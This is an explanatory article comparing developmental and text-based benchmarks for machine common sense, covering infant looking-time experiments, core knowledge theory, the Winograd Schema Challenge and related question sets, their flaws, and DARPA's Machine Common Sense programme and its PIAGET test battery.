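# Developmental benchmarks for machine common sense and general intelligence

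## Two ways to test a machine for common sense

In artificial intelligence research, common sense means the everyday knowledge of objects, people and places that nearly all humans share and rarely state. Anyone can immediately say whether an elephant would fit through a doorway, though few people have read the answer anywhere. Anyone who hears "I saw the Grand Canyon flying to New York" understands that the speaker was flying, although the grammar also allows the canyon to be. Both examples come from Gunning's *Machine Common Sense Concept Paper* (2018), a background document for what became a research programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency. Gunning divides this knowledge into intuitive physics (untaught expectations about how objects behave, such as that they persist when hidden), intuitive psychology (untaught expectations about what others want, know and will do) and the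 facts that an average adult has picked up.

People leave most common sense unsaid because their listeners already have it, which makes it hard to give to a machine. Engineers on the Cyc project spent about 35 years writing common sense down as logical rules. Gunning judged that the result was still not a generally useful service, mainly because its black-or-white concepts never quite matched human ones.

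A machine's common sense can be tested with a text benchmark or a developmental benchmark. A text benchmark uses written questions and answers, so the elephant problem becomes a sentence and the right answer is "no". A developmental benchmark is modelled on tasks that psychologists use with infants or young children. It might consist of films in which a ball rolls behind a screen and is sometimes, impossibly, gone when the screen comes down. Gunning described two systems worth building, one for each kind of test. One would learn from experience, like a child, and be tested on the milestones that infants reach by 18 months. The other would learn by reading the Web, like a research librarian, and be tested on written and picture-based questions.

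Each option has a weakness. A model that has read much of the Web may answer the elephant question correctly from sentences about elephants and doors, with no grasp of size. A film gives the system no sentences to remember, but the system doesn't report what it understood, so the tester needs another way to get an answer. Psychologists had to solve the same problem to test infants.

### Turing proposed both

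Both approaches start from *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950), which replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator sits in a separate room, types questions to a man and a woman, and tries to work out which is which. A machine then takes the man's place, and the new question is whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before. Turing wanted the exchange typed so that the machine's looks and voice would not count against it, and he thought it an advantage that the game separated intellectual abilities from physical ones. His sample questions ask for a sonnet, a sum and the winning move in a chess ending, all of which are beyond a one-year-old.

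Near the end of the paper, Turing considered how to build such a machine. He estimated that about sixty people working at his own pace could write the program in fifty years if they never had to throw anything away. He wanted a quicker method. Instead of simulating the adult mind, he asked, "why not rather try to produce one which simulates the child's?" The work would then have two parts, writing a child program and educating it. The experimenter would try one child machine after another and keep the better learners, much as evolution does but faster. Turing had already taught a simple child machine a few things, but he considered his teaching method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

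Turing pictured the child's brain as a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and he did not think the machine needed legs or even eyes. He took Helen Keller's education to show that teaching can work as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions somehow. He used the child only as a model for building the machine, and his test was still adult conversation. Developmental benchmarks base the test itself on what children can do.

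### From Piaget's search task to looking times

Psychologists have since described the child's mind more fully. For much of the twentieth century the leading account came from the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, who divided childhood into four stages, each building on the one before. In the sensorimotor stage, up to about two, children know the world by sensing it and acting on it. In the preoperational stage, to about seven, they use words and images but reason unreliably about things like quantity. In the concrete operational stage, they reason logically about things they can see or handle. They can reason about abstract propositions only in the last, formal operational stage, which IBE-UNESCO's *Cognitive development* places after the age of twelve.

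Piaget thought that young infants lack object permanence, the knowledge that objects continue to exist when out of sight. His evidence was a search task in which an attractive toy is covered with a cloth. Babies younger than about nine months don't try to lift the cloth, though they can grasp both the cloth and the toy. Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985), in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, pointed out that finding the toy also requires carrying out one action to make another possible, a skill that Piaget himself observed only from about nine months. A younger baby might therefore know where the toy is but be unable to organise the search.

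Psychologists needed a test that did not require infants to use their hands. Most settled on violation of expectation, in which researchers infer what an infant expects from its stronger response to an event that should not happen. As Baillargeon, Li and colleagues (2009) describe it in *An Account of Infants' Physical Reasoning*, the infant sees one event that fits the expectation under study and one that breaks it. If infants reliably look longer at the second, and suitable controls rule out more mundane explanations, the experimenter concludes that they had the expectation.

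The 1985 experiment shows how much depends on those controls. Twenty-one infants, a little over five months old on average, each sat on a parent's lap facing a wooden screen with its hinge on the floor. The screen swung back and forth through a half-circle, like a drawbridge, until the infant grew bored with it, which the experimenters defined as a drop of at least half in looking time over three trials in a row. They then stood a yellow box behind the screen and alternated two events. In the possible event the screen rose, hid the box, stopped at 120 degrees where it touched the box, and came back down. In the impossible event it carried on through the full 180 degrees as if nothing were there, and when it came back the box stood where it had stood before. (A one-way mirror let the experimenters switch the infant's view, halfway through, to an identical stage with no box in the way.)

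The design is clever because the infants had already watched the full half-circle again and again. An infant who took no account of the hidden box should therefore have found the shorter swing newer and looked longer at that possible event. Instead, the infants looked longer at the impossible full swing on all three pairs of trials, by a margin that chance alone would produce about four times in ten thousand. To check whether infants simply prefer to watch larger swings, Baillargeon and colleagues showed another 22 infants the same two movements with the box off to one side, where the screen could not hit it. That group had no overall preference, although the infants who saw the full swing first looked longer at it on the first pair.

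Baillargeon and colleagues concluded that five-month-olds know that a hidden object still exists in its place and that one solid object cannot pass through another. Critics of this conclusion include Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), who argued in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?* that novelty and familiarity explain the looking times.

Testers can apply the same method to a world model, which is a network trained to predict how a scene will develop. They measure how far each new frame departs from the network's prediction, since the network has no gaze to measure. A larger error on the impossible film than on the possible one corresponds to an infant's longer look. Gunning asked for a measurable signal of this kind so that testers could compare a model's results directly with those of infants.

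### Core knowledge

Results like those of the drawbridge experiment led Elizabeth Spelke, one of the three experimenters, to core knowledge, the general theory that humans start life with a few separate systems for objects, agents, places, number, shape and social partners. Her book *What Babies Know* (2022) draws on fifty years of such research. Her summary of the book, *Précis of What Babies Know* (Spelke, 2024), places these systems between perception and belief. They work from birth, automatically and without awareness, as perception does, but like beliefs they concern things nobody can directly see, such as the solidity of an object one has not touched or the intention behind a movement.

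The theory is most exact about objects. Kinzler and Spelke (2007) state three principles in *Core systems in human cognition*. Cohesion means that objects move as connected, bounded wholes. Continuity means that they move along connected, unobstructed paths. Contact means that one object affects another's motion only when they touch. The impossible drawbridge violates continuity because the box obstructs the screen's path.

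Infants do not expect agents to follow these rules. A person can make someone across the room turn round without touching them, and infants accept that people can act at a distance. They expect an agent to have a goal and to pursue it reasonably efficiently. The table gives one finding for each of the six domains, all from Kinzler and Spelke's review except the drawbridge finding.

| Domain | A finding that illustrates it |
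|---|---|
| Objects | Five-month-olds look longer when a screen seems to pass through a hidden box |
| Agents | Infants treat a person's actions as aimed at goals, but not the motions of inanimate objects |
| Places | Young children who have lost their bearings find them again by the shape of the room, and often ignore a coloured wall |
| Number | Infants can tell two large sets apart without counting, if the ratio between them is big enough |
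| Shape | Mundurukú children and adults in the Amazon, with little or no schooling, pick out geometric relations in pictures |
| Social partners | Six-month-olds look longer at a woman who has spoken to them in their native language |

Several of these systems have characteristic limits. Infants keep track of about three objects at once, and adults whose attention is fully occupied manage only three or four. Kinzler and Spelke use such limits to argue that the same system is at work in infants, adults, other animals and people of very different cultures. These limits complicate machine testing, because a network that could track thirty hidden objects would pass every infant test of object permanence without doing it the way infants do.

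The list has also changed over time. Spelke (1994) named four domains, Spelke and Kinzler (2007) described four systems and hints of a fifth, and the list now has six. Gunning reports that psychologists also disagree about whether the domains work separately or interact from the beginning of life. He found agreement, though, that these abilities appear early in children and that later learning depends on them. This leaves open whether anything follows for machines.

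### Moravec's paradox

People develop basic abilities before advanced ones, so we can assume that a mathematician knows hidden objects still exist. Machines have never followed that order. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests, but that getting one to see and move about as well as a one-year-old was hard and perhaps impossible. He explained this pattern, known as Moravec's paradox, by arguing that evolution has refined perception and movement for a billion years, whereas abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old and feels hard only because humans are new to it.

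Moravec's paradox is well known but little tested. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, Narayanan objects that it depends on which tasks researchers find interesting. Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as tic-tac-toe, and many are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. Researchers tend to leave these out, which makes it look as if tasks that are easy for people are generally hard for machines, and vice versa. Narayanan adds that computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until machines became much better at recognising objects around 2012.

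Recent robotics results partly fit Moravec's observation. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, tested language models as controllers of simulated and real robots. When a model had to steer a robot arm movement by movement through kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove, it finished between 0 and 5.5 per cent of them, depending on the model. No model got a collapsed humanoid robot to stand up. The same models did much better when a separate, already trained controller moved the joints, and newer models generally beat older ones. The tests date from July 2026, and newer models have appeared since. They also concern movement more than expectation, and a system could be very bad at walking but still correctly predict that a ball hidden behind a screen will be there when the screen is removed.

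### Three claims that need different evidence

Someone who argues that developmental tests should come before text tests may mean any of three things, and people often run them together.

The prerequisite claim is that a machine cannot reach general intelligence (competence across the whole range of intellectual tasks that people handle) without first having early childhood abilities. Gunning comes close to this claim when he calls the lack of common sense perhaps the greatest barrier between narrow applications and more general, human-like systems. So does Narayanan, who speculates that a system may not be able to learn abstract reasoning apart from the older skills that support it in animals. A machine that was generally intelligent by some agreed measure but failed tests that infants pass would refute the claim. A checkers program does not, because it has only a single skill. Evidence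 for the claim has to be less direct. Researchers might find that models weak in the early abilities always stall at the same point in the later ones, or that disabling an early ability inside a network also impairs the later ones. If the measure of general intelligence already includes an early ability, such as knowing that hidden objects persist, the claim is true by definition and no experiment can test it.

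The more modest diagnostic claim is that failure on early childhood tasks shows that high scores on text overstate what a machine understands. It does not imply that the early abilities must come first, or that anyone should build them. The claim would gain support if models that fail the childhood tasks also failed in other situations where their text scores had led people to expect success, and if their correct text answers rested on shortcuts, meaning surface regularities that let a model answer correctly without the ability being tested. It would lose support if the failures came from flaws in the test, such as unfamiliar animation or a clumsy way of collecting answers, and disappeared once testers fixed them. It would also lose support if the failures did not predict a model's behaviour elsewhere.

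The route claim is that building childhood abilities first is the best way to build general intelligence. It does not depend on the prerequisite claim, because the best route need not be the only one. Nor does it follow from the diagnostic claim, because a test can expose a fault without showing the most efficient way to fix it. Testing the route claim requires comparing systems. The evidence would support it if a system that started from infant abilities then learned language, planning or science from less data than a rival trained on text from the outset, or progressed further with the same resources. It would count against the claim if the rival reached the same level sooner, or acquired the infant abilities without being trained specifically for them. In 1950, Turing described a similar choice between starting a machine on an abstract activity such as chess and teaching it English as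 one teaches a child, after giving it the best sense organs money could buy. He did not know which was right and thought people should try both.

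## Tests of common sense given in text

Some developmental tests that psychologists wrote for young children are also text benchmarks, because their questions and answers are in words. *Measuring an Artificial Intelligence System's Performance on a Verbal IQ Test* (Ohlsson, Sloan and colleagues, 2015) describes a 2013 experiment with one of these tests at the University of Illinois at Chicago. The group tested ConceptNet 4, a database of everyday facts from MIT, on the verbal part of the Wechsler Preschool and Primary Scale of Intelligence, an IQ test for children aged four to seven. Members of the public had typed in the facts over the web. Each fact links two concepts by one of about twenty relations. For example, "is a" links "fawn" to "deer".

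To answer a question, the system reduced it to its main concepts and returned the fact that best matched them. The researchers added fewer than 500 lines of code to improve the matching. If a question began with "why", for example, the code accepted only facts about such things as causes, uses and wishes. A psychologist on the team marked the answers using the test's guide. The table shows the system's results when it is treated as a child who has just turned four. Children average 10 on each subtest, and about two-thirds score between 7 and 13. The real questions are proprietary, so the researchers made up the examples in the same style.

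| Subtest | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | What is a house? | 13 |
| Similarities | Pen and pencil are both ... | 13 |
| Information | Where can you find a penguin? | 10 |
| Word reasoning | You can see through it. It is square and you can open it. | 7 |
| Comprehension | Why do people shake hands? | 7 |

The standard combination of subtests gave a verbal IQ of 100, which is average for a four-year-old. The same answers would earn a five-year-old 88 and a seven-year-old 72. The result also depends heavily on which three subtests are used. The system scored at the 79th percentile of four-year-olds with its three best subtests and at the 21st with its three worst.

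"Why" questions make up most of the comprehension subtest, on which the system earned only two points. The system can answer a vocabulary question by looking up a stored fact, but a "why" question usually needs an explanation that nobody has stored. When the researchers asked in practice why we put on sunscreen in summer, the system replied that sunscreen is used for a box. It often made mistakes that no child would make. After three clues to the word "lion", the last of which described a big yellowish-brown cat, its five best guesses were dog, farm, creature, home and cat.

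Some of these mistakes came from the code's clumsy handling of language. At first the code split "shake hands" into "shake" and "hand" while also keeping the whole phrase, and the top answer to why people shake hands involved an epileptic fit. Once the code kept only the whole phrase, the answers were about thanking people and meeting friends. The score therefore depends on the researchers' code as well as the database.

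The university announced the result under the headline *Computer smart as a 4-year-old* (Galatzer-Levy, 2013). Robert Sloan, one of the researchers, said in the announcement that scores this uneven in a child "might be a symptom that something was wrong". Ohlsson and colleagues reject the headline's interpretation. An IQ score is a useful summary of a child because children who can define words can usually also explain things. ConceptNet could define words without being able to explain things, so its average of 100 describes none of its abilities very well.

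### The Winograd Schema Challenge

In *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern proposed a written test meant to be trivially easy for adults and impossible for machines to fake. It consists of short questions about pronouns and is named after the computer scientist Terry Winograd, who published the original example in 1972. They offered it as an alternative to Turing's game, which they argued rewards deception. To win that game, a machine must lie about its height or its parents, and programs in real contests had got by on jokes and evasions.

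The best-known Winograd schema is the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." Asked what is too big, a person would obviously answer the trophy. If "small" replaces "big", the answer becomes the suitcase. The two sentences are a matched pair, meaning they differ only in the feature that decides the correct answer. The test gives a machine only one sentence from each pair, chosen at random.

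This design defeats many shortcuts. A program that always picks the first noun, or the nearest one, gets one sentence of each pair right and the other wrong, so on average it scores 50 per cent, the same as guessing. The changed word could still give away the answer, so Levesque and colleagues ruled out pairs in which it fits only one of the nouns, as "pregnant" fits women but not pills, or is strongly associated with one of them, as "fast" is with racecars. In that example, they replaced the racecar with a delivery truck. They called the result "Google-proof", provided that nobody had posted the answers on the web.

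Winograd schemas were hard to write. Davis wrote about three an hour, and the standard collection has only 273 sentences. For several years, the schemas also seemed hard for programs to solve. Six programs entered the only contest, in 2016. The best scored 58 per cent, according to the project's web page, NYU's *The Winograd Schema Challenge*. The organisers awarded no prizes and cancelled the second round.

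Language models then solved the schemas within about three years. A language model learns to predict words from a very large amount of text, so it can compare whether the sentence is more probable with "the trophy" or "the suitcase" in place of "it". *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) traces the scores on the standard collection. A model reached 63.7 per cent in 2018, Kocijan's own system reached 72.5 in May 2019, and another reached 90.1 that November. People had scored about 92 per cent on a large part of the same collection. The 2019 systems relied on fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on examples of the task. The system that scored 90.1 was fine-tuned on WinoGrande, a set of about 44,000 similar problems written by paid online workers. But in 2020 the language model GPT-3 scored 88.3 per cent without any fine-tuning.

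In February 2011 Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis that the challenge would attract "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" that would not address the problem of understanding. Davis and Morgenstern, who helped create the test, came to agree. They wrote with Kocijan and others that it had been a mistake to assume a machine needs common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to.

This is relevant to the prerequisite claim because one ability had seemed necessary for another, and Kocijan and colleagues argue that it wasn't. The scores alone don't establish this, since a model might also do well because it has learned from text how sizes and containers work. Kocijan and colleagues thought that unlikely because language models of the time kept making nonsensical mistakes elsewhere, so their argument is weaker for any later model that makes fewer of them.

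### Physical, social and abductive questions

The Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle, built much larger sets of multiple-choice questions, several of which DARPA adopted for its common sense programme. One set, *PIQA* (Bisk, Zellers and colleagues, 2019), is about physical objects. One question asks how to make an outdoor pillow. The choices are to blow into a trash bag and tie it with a rubber band, or to do the same with a tin can. Bisk and colleagues expected such questions to be hard for language models because people rarely write down facts this obvious. They showed their question writers craft projects from the website Instructables to get beyond the most familiar uses of familiar tools.

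Social IQa tests common sense about people. In an example from *SocialIQA* (Sap, Rashkin and colleagues, 2019), Alex has spilled food all over the floor, and the model must choose whether Alex will now want to taste it, mop it up or run around in it. When people invent wrong answers to such questions, they tend to leave clues that the answers are wrong, such as too many negations. Sap and colleagues therefore took some wrong answers from the correct answers to a different question about the same story. For example, "I have slippery hands" is a good answer to what happened before the spill, so it can serve as a wrong answer to what Alex will want next.

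The third set is about abductive reasoning, which means finding the most plausible explanation for an observation. In an example from *Abductive Commonsense Reasoning* (Bhagavatula, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019), Carl goes to a shop desperate for flour tortillas and leaves very frustrated. The two possible explanations are that the cashier was rude and that the shop had only corn tortillas. The rude cashier would be the better guess if we knew only that a customer left frustrated, but the corn tortillas are the better explanation once we know what Carl wanted.

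Models improved quickly on all three. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the best model at release and for UNICORN. Lourie, Le Bras and colleagues (2021), in *UNICORN on RAINBOW*, trained UNICORN on six common sense question sets together and then fine-tuned it on individual ones.

| Question set | Released | Chance | Best model at release | UNICORN, March 2021 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
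| Social IQa | April 2019 | 33.3 | 64.5 | 83.2 | 84.4 |
| Abductive questions | August 2019 | 50 | 68.9 | 87.3 | 91.4 |
| PIQA | November 2019 | 50 | 77.1 | 90.1 | 94.9 |

In two years, models had come within five points of people on every set. They approached human scores even faster on SWAG, which asks what happens next in a short scene. Zellers and colleagues (2019) report in *HellaSwag* that models scored under 60 per cent when SWAG appeared in 2018, but Google's language model BERT soon passed 86, compared with 88 for people. They replaced SWAG with a harder version, also called HellaSwag, on which UNICORN scored 93.9 per cent.

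The starting scores are low partly because of how researchers chose the questions. Bhagavatula and colleagues used adversarial filtering, in which a model tries the candidate questions and the researchers keep those it tends to get wrong. BERT scored 88 per cent on the abductive questions before filtering and less than 69 per cent afterwards. The filter removes questions whose wording gives away the answer, but it may also remove questions that the model answers correctly without relying on such wording. The gap between BERT's 69 per cent and the human score of 91 per cent is therefore poor evidence of how much common sense BERT lacked.

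### What critics found in the questions

The most common complaint is about annotation artefacts, patterns that question writers unintentionally leave in the answers. A simple check is to hide the question. When Sap and colleagues gave BERT only the three possible answers from Social IQa, without the story or question, it still chose correctly 45.5 per cent of the time. With the story and question included, it scored 66 per cent. BERT could therefore get more than a third of its advantage over guessing from the answers alone, even though Sap and colleagues had designed the wrong answers to prevent this. On the filtered abductive questions, the share was about half.

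Matched pairs also had shortcuts. In *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks*, Trichelair and colleagues (2018) examined whether high scores on Winograd schemas and SWAG show common sense. They identified 37 of the 273 Winograd sentences (13.6 per cent) as solvable from word associations. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and somebody has to get "it" repaired, and people repair roofs much more often than trees. The flaw is limited, since a model that solved only those sentences and guessed at the rest would score about 57 per cent.

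WinoGrande had a worse problem, because its filter for removing sentences whose wording gave away the answer often removed one sentence of a pair and kept the other. Kocijan and colleagues found that 56 per cent of the remaining sentences had no partner. The dataset therefore lost much of the protection against shortcuts that Levesque's original paired design had provided.

Other questions were badly written. In one WinoGrande sentence, a waiter could not cover round tables with square tablecloths because the tablecloths were square, which gives the answer away. Bisk and colleagues found that some of the answers counted as model mistakes on PIQA were correct, though it took a web search to confirm this. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025) examines HellaSwag for nonsensical text, questions with more than one right answer, and answers that a model can guess without the prompt. HellaSwag's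 faults still matter because developers still report scores on it for recent models such as Gemma 3 and OLMo 3.

Models may also have seen the questions before. Davis published the Winograd collection on the web, where language models get much of their training text. *WinoWhat* (2025) reports that every model tested scored lower on paraphrased WinoGrande sentences than on the originals. The drop also appeared on sentences that were not in the models' training data, so memorization doesn't fully explain it. A person who understands why a trophy won't fit in a suitcase should still understand when the sentence is reworded, which makes this drop a more serious problem than leaked answers. The models tested, such as LLaMA 2 and Gemma 2, are now old.

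The human scores are less reliable than they look. Estimates for the standard Winograd collection range from 86.5 to about 92 per cent. The PIQA figure comes from a majority vote among people who had done well on a qualifying test, so it is higher than an average person's score would be. "Human-level" performance on these tests can therefore mean matching either a typical online worker or a panel of good ones. *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a newer reasoning benchmark, lists inconsistent human baselines among the common faults of such tests, along with leaked data and reliance on multiple choice.

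### Cleaned and newly written questions

The best models still score highly on the Winograd sentences after faulty questions are removed, which suggests that their high scores did not come mainly from the faults. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, checked fifteen old benchmarks by hand and removed or corrected the bad questions. They removed only 5 of the 200 Winograd sentences. On the remaining 195, the best model, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, made three errors, a score of 98.5 per cent, which is well above the usual human figure. OpenAI's o1 made five errors at its highest setting, and weaker models made up to 39.

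Vendrow and colleagues nevertheless drew a critical conclusion, because they were looking for perfect reliability on easy questions. Most of the models they tested in January 2025 misread a sentence about someone for whom stirring coffee with a pen was a bad idea because "it got full of ink". The models said that "it" was the pen rather than the coffee. A pen is usually full of ink, so the mistake looks like the kind of word association that Levesque and colleagues tried to exclude. Such errors are rare in the best models and do not invalidate the high scores.

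If a model has already memorised a test's answers, cleaning the test doesn't help, and new questions are needed. For *Global PIQA* (2025), more than 350 researchers from over 65 countries produced everyday questions in more than 100 languages, mostly by hand and without translating existing ones. Over half concern local foods, customs and similar topics. The researchers also translated a separate set of 103 culturally neutral questions into 131 language varieties. In results that include models from 2026, some commercial systems average over 90 per cent on both sets. This is strong evidence that models don't pass only because they have seen the answers.

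Scores in some languages are far below the average. On the translated questions, the best result in Ekpeye, a Nigerian language, is 33 per cent, when guessing among four answers would give 25. The best models answer the same questions well in English, so they presumably fail because they can't process the question in Ekpeye, not because they lack facts such as what sugar does in water. In Lingala, the best score is 92 per cent on the translated questions but only 72 on those written by Lingala speakers, which suggests that models are better at the language than at questions about daily life where it is spoken.

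A model must understand both the language and the situation to answer questions in a text benchmark correctly, so a failure can come from misunderstanding either. Five-month-olds in the drawbridge experiment, by contrast, reacted to a hidden box before they could understand a sentence about it.

### Why researchers used text, and what it leaves out

Text tests spread because they are convenient. A psychologist has to give the Wechsler test to one child at a time, and its publisher reportedly tried it on 1,700 children to establish what was normal at each age. For Social IQa, online workers produced nearly 38,000 questions, and a program can mark the answers in moments. According to Lourie and colleagues, a new set of questions can cost tens of thousands of dollars, but once it exists, every laboratory can use it on every new model, which makes it easy to follow progress from month to month.

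Automatic marking works best when the model only has to choose an answer. Kocijan and colleagues found that only one of the 48 common sense tasks they examined in BIG-bench, a large public collection of tests for language models, allowed answers in the model's own words. In 2013, Charles Ortiz and others suggested requiring models to explain their answers to Winograd schemas, but the organisers decided against it because they had no clear way to grade an explanation. When researchers later offered models several explanations to choose from, models that had resolved the pronoun correctly often picked the wrong explanation. Those models came before today's chatbots, which readily explain their answers. Unlike Winograd schemas, the child's IQ test required free answers from the start, and its "why" questions exposed a weakness in ConceptNet that a choice between two nouns could have hidden.

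The questions also cover common sense unevenly. Only one Winograd schema involves what one person knows about another's beliefs, which psychologists test in children with false-belief stories. Hardly any involve crafts such as knitting, which depend on how stiff and flexible things behave together. New questions can fill these gaps, and *Global PIQA* has already filled some.

More text questions cannot show whether a model can apply its knowledge outside text. Kocijan and colleagues point out that the same facts about size explain the sentence about a trophy that doesn't fit in a suitcase, a film of someone packing, and a robot's failure to get a carton into a box. A person who understands the sentence will probably follow the film too, but a machine trained on text has to be tested on the film separately.

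## DARPA's Machine Common Sense programme

In October 2018 DARPA invited proposals for Machine Common Sense, a four-year programme that would fund both the developmental approach and the text approach. Gunning, its first manager, said in the launch announcement (DARPA, 2018) that people acquire "the fundamental building blocks of intelligence and common sense" in their first few years, and that psychologists had described those years well enough to give engineers targets.

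DARPA's call for proposals, *Machine Common Sense (MCS)* (2018), sought several teams to build child-like systems, one team to write the tests for those systems, and several more to build systems that learn from the Web. DARPA expected the teams building child-like systems to include developmental psychologists as well as AI researchers, but the Web teams did not need psychologists. The child-like systems could have knowledge built in from the start or learn everything from scratch.

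### Milestones for one half, questions for the other

Gunning drew up the milestones for the child-like systems from published research, most of it on infants. He listed ten for objects, eleven for agents and four for places. The table gives a sample.

| Domain | Milestone | Evidence that Gunning cites |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Objects persist when briefly hidden | A study of infants aged two and a half months |
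| Objects | Objects do not pass through one another | The drawbridge experiment, at five months |
| Objects | Unseen objects can cause visible events | A study of infants aged 10 and 12 months |
| Agents | Agents act efficiently | A study of six-month-olds |
| Agents | Some outcomes cost an agent more effort than others | A study of ten-month-olds |
| Places | One can keep track of one's own location while moving | Research that includes work on animals |

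Gunning warned that the ages were approximate and that psychologists might divide up the abilities differently. DARPA wanted systems to have the abilities of an 18-month-old by the end of the programme, but did not ask them to acquire those abilities in the order that children do.

Each milestone had three levels of test. At the prediction level, a system watched the kind of film that psychologists show to infants and had to signal when something unexpected happened. At the experience level, the testers introduced a new object, agent or place, and the system had to learn its properties. At the problem-solving level, it had to complete a task. For the milestone about hidden objects, a system might have to react when a ball vanished behind a screen, learn how an unfamiliar toy rolled, and then fetch the toy from behind the screen.

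The web-reading systems were supposed to match the general knowledge of an average American adult in 2018. DARPA tested them on five sets of questions from the Allen Institute for AI, including the physical, social and abductive questions described above and one set that used images. The institute kept the final test questions private and limited how often each team could submit a system, to prevent teams from tuning their systems to the answers.

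DARPA set yearly targets for both halves, though it did not plan to base funding decisions mainly on them. The first three target columns in the table give the percentage of milestones on which a child-like system should match human performance. The last column gives the percentage of questions in each set that a web-reading system should answer correctly.

| Year | Prediction | Learning from experience | Problem solving | Web-reading questions |
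|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | none | none | 50 |
| 2 | 50 | 30 | none | 60 |
| 3 | 60 | 50 | 30 | 70 |
| 4 | 80 | 80 for objects, 50 for agents and places | 50 | 80 |

The question-answering targets were easy to meet. Guessing was enough to meet the first-year target on the physical and abductive questions. By March 2021, less than two years after the programme's planned start, UNICORN had passed the fourth-year target on the physical, abductive and social questions.

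### How the PIAGET tests work

The team that wrote the tests called its battery PIAGET, short for Psychometric Intelligent Agent Graphical Environment and Testbed. Engineers at the contractor CACI built it with three developmental psychologists, including David Moore of Pitzer College. Moore's CV lists the grant as just under $2 million for 2019 to 2024. *Leveraging Developmental Psychology to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence* (Moore, Oakes and colleagues, 2022) describes the design. By then the team had eight violation-of-expectation tasks and expected to have about 40 tasks of all kinds when the programme ended.

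In a violation-of-expectation task, the system watches a short animated film and labels it plausible or implausible. Moore and colleagues adapted this method from IntPhys, an earlier set of physics films. A system that judges one film at a time needs a cut-off for how surprising a film must be to count as implausible. If the cut-off is badly placed, the system can mislabel films even when its expectations are sound. Infant experiments don't need a cut-off because psychologists compare how long infants look at two events.

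Babies and machines also differ in their training. Babies arrive at a laboratory with months of experience of real objects but none of the laboratory's stage, so their expectations there must come from what they learned elsewhere. Machines have no such everyday experience, so Moore and colleagues gave the developers a scene generator, which makes practice films set in the same simulated rooms as the test.

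The generator had two deliberate limits. It made only plausible films, so a network could not use it to learn what a vanishing object looks like and then recognise one in the test. It also left out some of the test's shapes, sizes and movements. The developers knew which abilities the team would test and could train on any other data. Moore and colleagues wanted to know whether a system could apply what it had learned to new cases, which they consider one of the few agreed features of common sense.

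The films follow a factorial design, in which the testers choose a few features of a scene and make films for every combination of them. The collision films, for example, vary three features: whether the two objects move at the same distance from the viewer, so that they can collide, whether the objects are familiar from training, and whether the collision happens in view or behind a screen. A system that fails only with new objects has trouble generalising, and one that fails only when the collision is behind the screen has probably lost track of the hidden objects.

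The object permanence films combine three kinds of object, three kinds of movement and three outcomes, for 27 combinations. Either nothing odd happens, an object vanishes, or an object appears from nowhere. Moore and colleagues separated vanishing from appearing because adults notice a sudden appearance more readily, while infants are better at noticing a disappearance. A system's errors might therefore resemble those of one age group more than the other.

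### One task, cell by cell

The clearest example is the task on spatiotemporal continuity, one of Kinzler and Spelke's three principles about objects. In each film, an object crosses a room. In the implausible films, it disappears partway and reappears a moment later where it would have been if it had kept moving.

Half the films have no screens, so the object disappears in full view. The other half have two screens with a gap between them. Both screens first lift to rule out a second object already hidden behind them. They come down, and the object passes behind the first screen. In the plausible version, it crosses the gap, goes behind the second screen and comes out at the far side. In the implausible version, it comes out at the far side without ever appearing in the gap. To notice the problem, a system has to expect the hidden object to appear in the gap.

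The design has four features:

- The object moves straight across, moves across while also getting nearer or farther away, or flies in on an arc.
- The film is plausible or implausible.
- The room has two screens or none.
- The object is familiar from training or new.

There are 24 combinations (3 × 2 × 2 × 2), or cells. The team makes a film for each cell and keeps everything else the same, such as wall colour and floor texture, so that each plausible film has a matching implausible one. The team repeats this with different walls, floors and screens until it has fifty test sets, or 1,200 films if each cell has one film per set. A system therefore can't do well across all fifty sets by reacting to a particular floor.

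A single score would discard most of this information. The table shows three imaginary systems that all label 75 per cent of the films correctly. Each column covers six of the 24 cells.

| Imaginary system | No screens, plausible | No screens, implausible | Screens, plausible | Screens, implausible | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgets hidden objects | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 75 |
| Is too quick to label films implausible | 50 | 100 | 50 | 100 | 75 |
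| Guesses when the object is new | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |

The first system lacks the ability the task tests. It detects when an object vanishes in full view, but not when a hidden object fails to appear in the gap. The second detects every violation but also raises many false alarms, so its developers might only need to adjust its cut-off. The third system's scores look uniformly mediocre until the testers separate the films by object. It then scores 100 per cent with familiar objects and 50 per cent with new ones. These faults need different repairs, but a leaderboard would rank the three systems equal.

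Each cell has only fifty films, and a system that guesses will usually get between 18 and 32 of them right, so a small difference between two cells means little. Comparisons between halves of the design are much more reliable because each half has 600 films. Moore and colleagues recommend looking for strong and weak cells first, then using statistics to check whether the differences are real.

The results come from systems that the programme's teams built. On average, these systems labelled plausible films more accurately without screens, and they did better with objects moving in a straight line than with objects moving on an arc. Some systems handled new objects better than others did.

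Every system was also more likely to call a plausible film implausible than the reverse, an implausibility bias that Moore and colleagues found in every test of object knowledge they had run. They advise developers to allow for it in training but don't explain its cause. Badly placed cut-offs could produce it, and so could training on a narrow range of plausible films, if the system then treated anything unfamiliar as impossible. Bogartz and colleagues objected to the drawbridge experiment on similar grounds, arguing that the infants were reacting to novelty.

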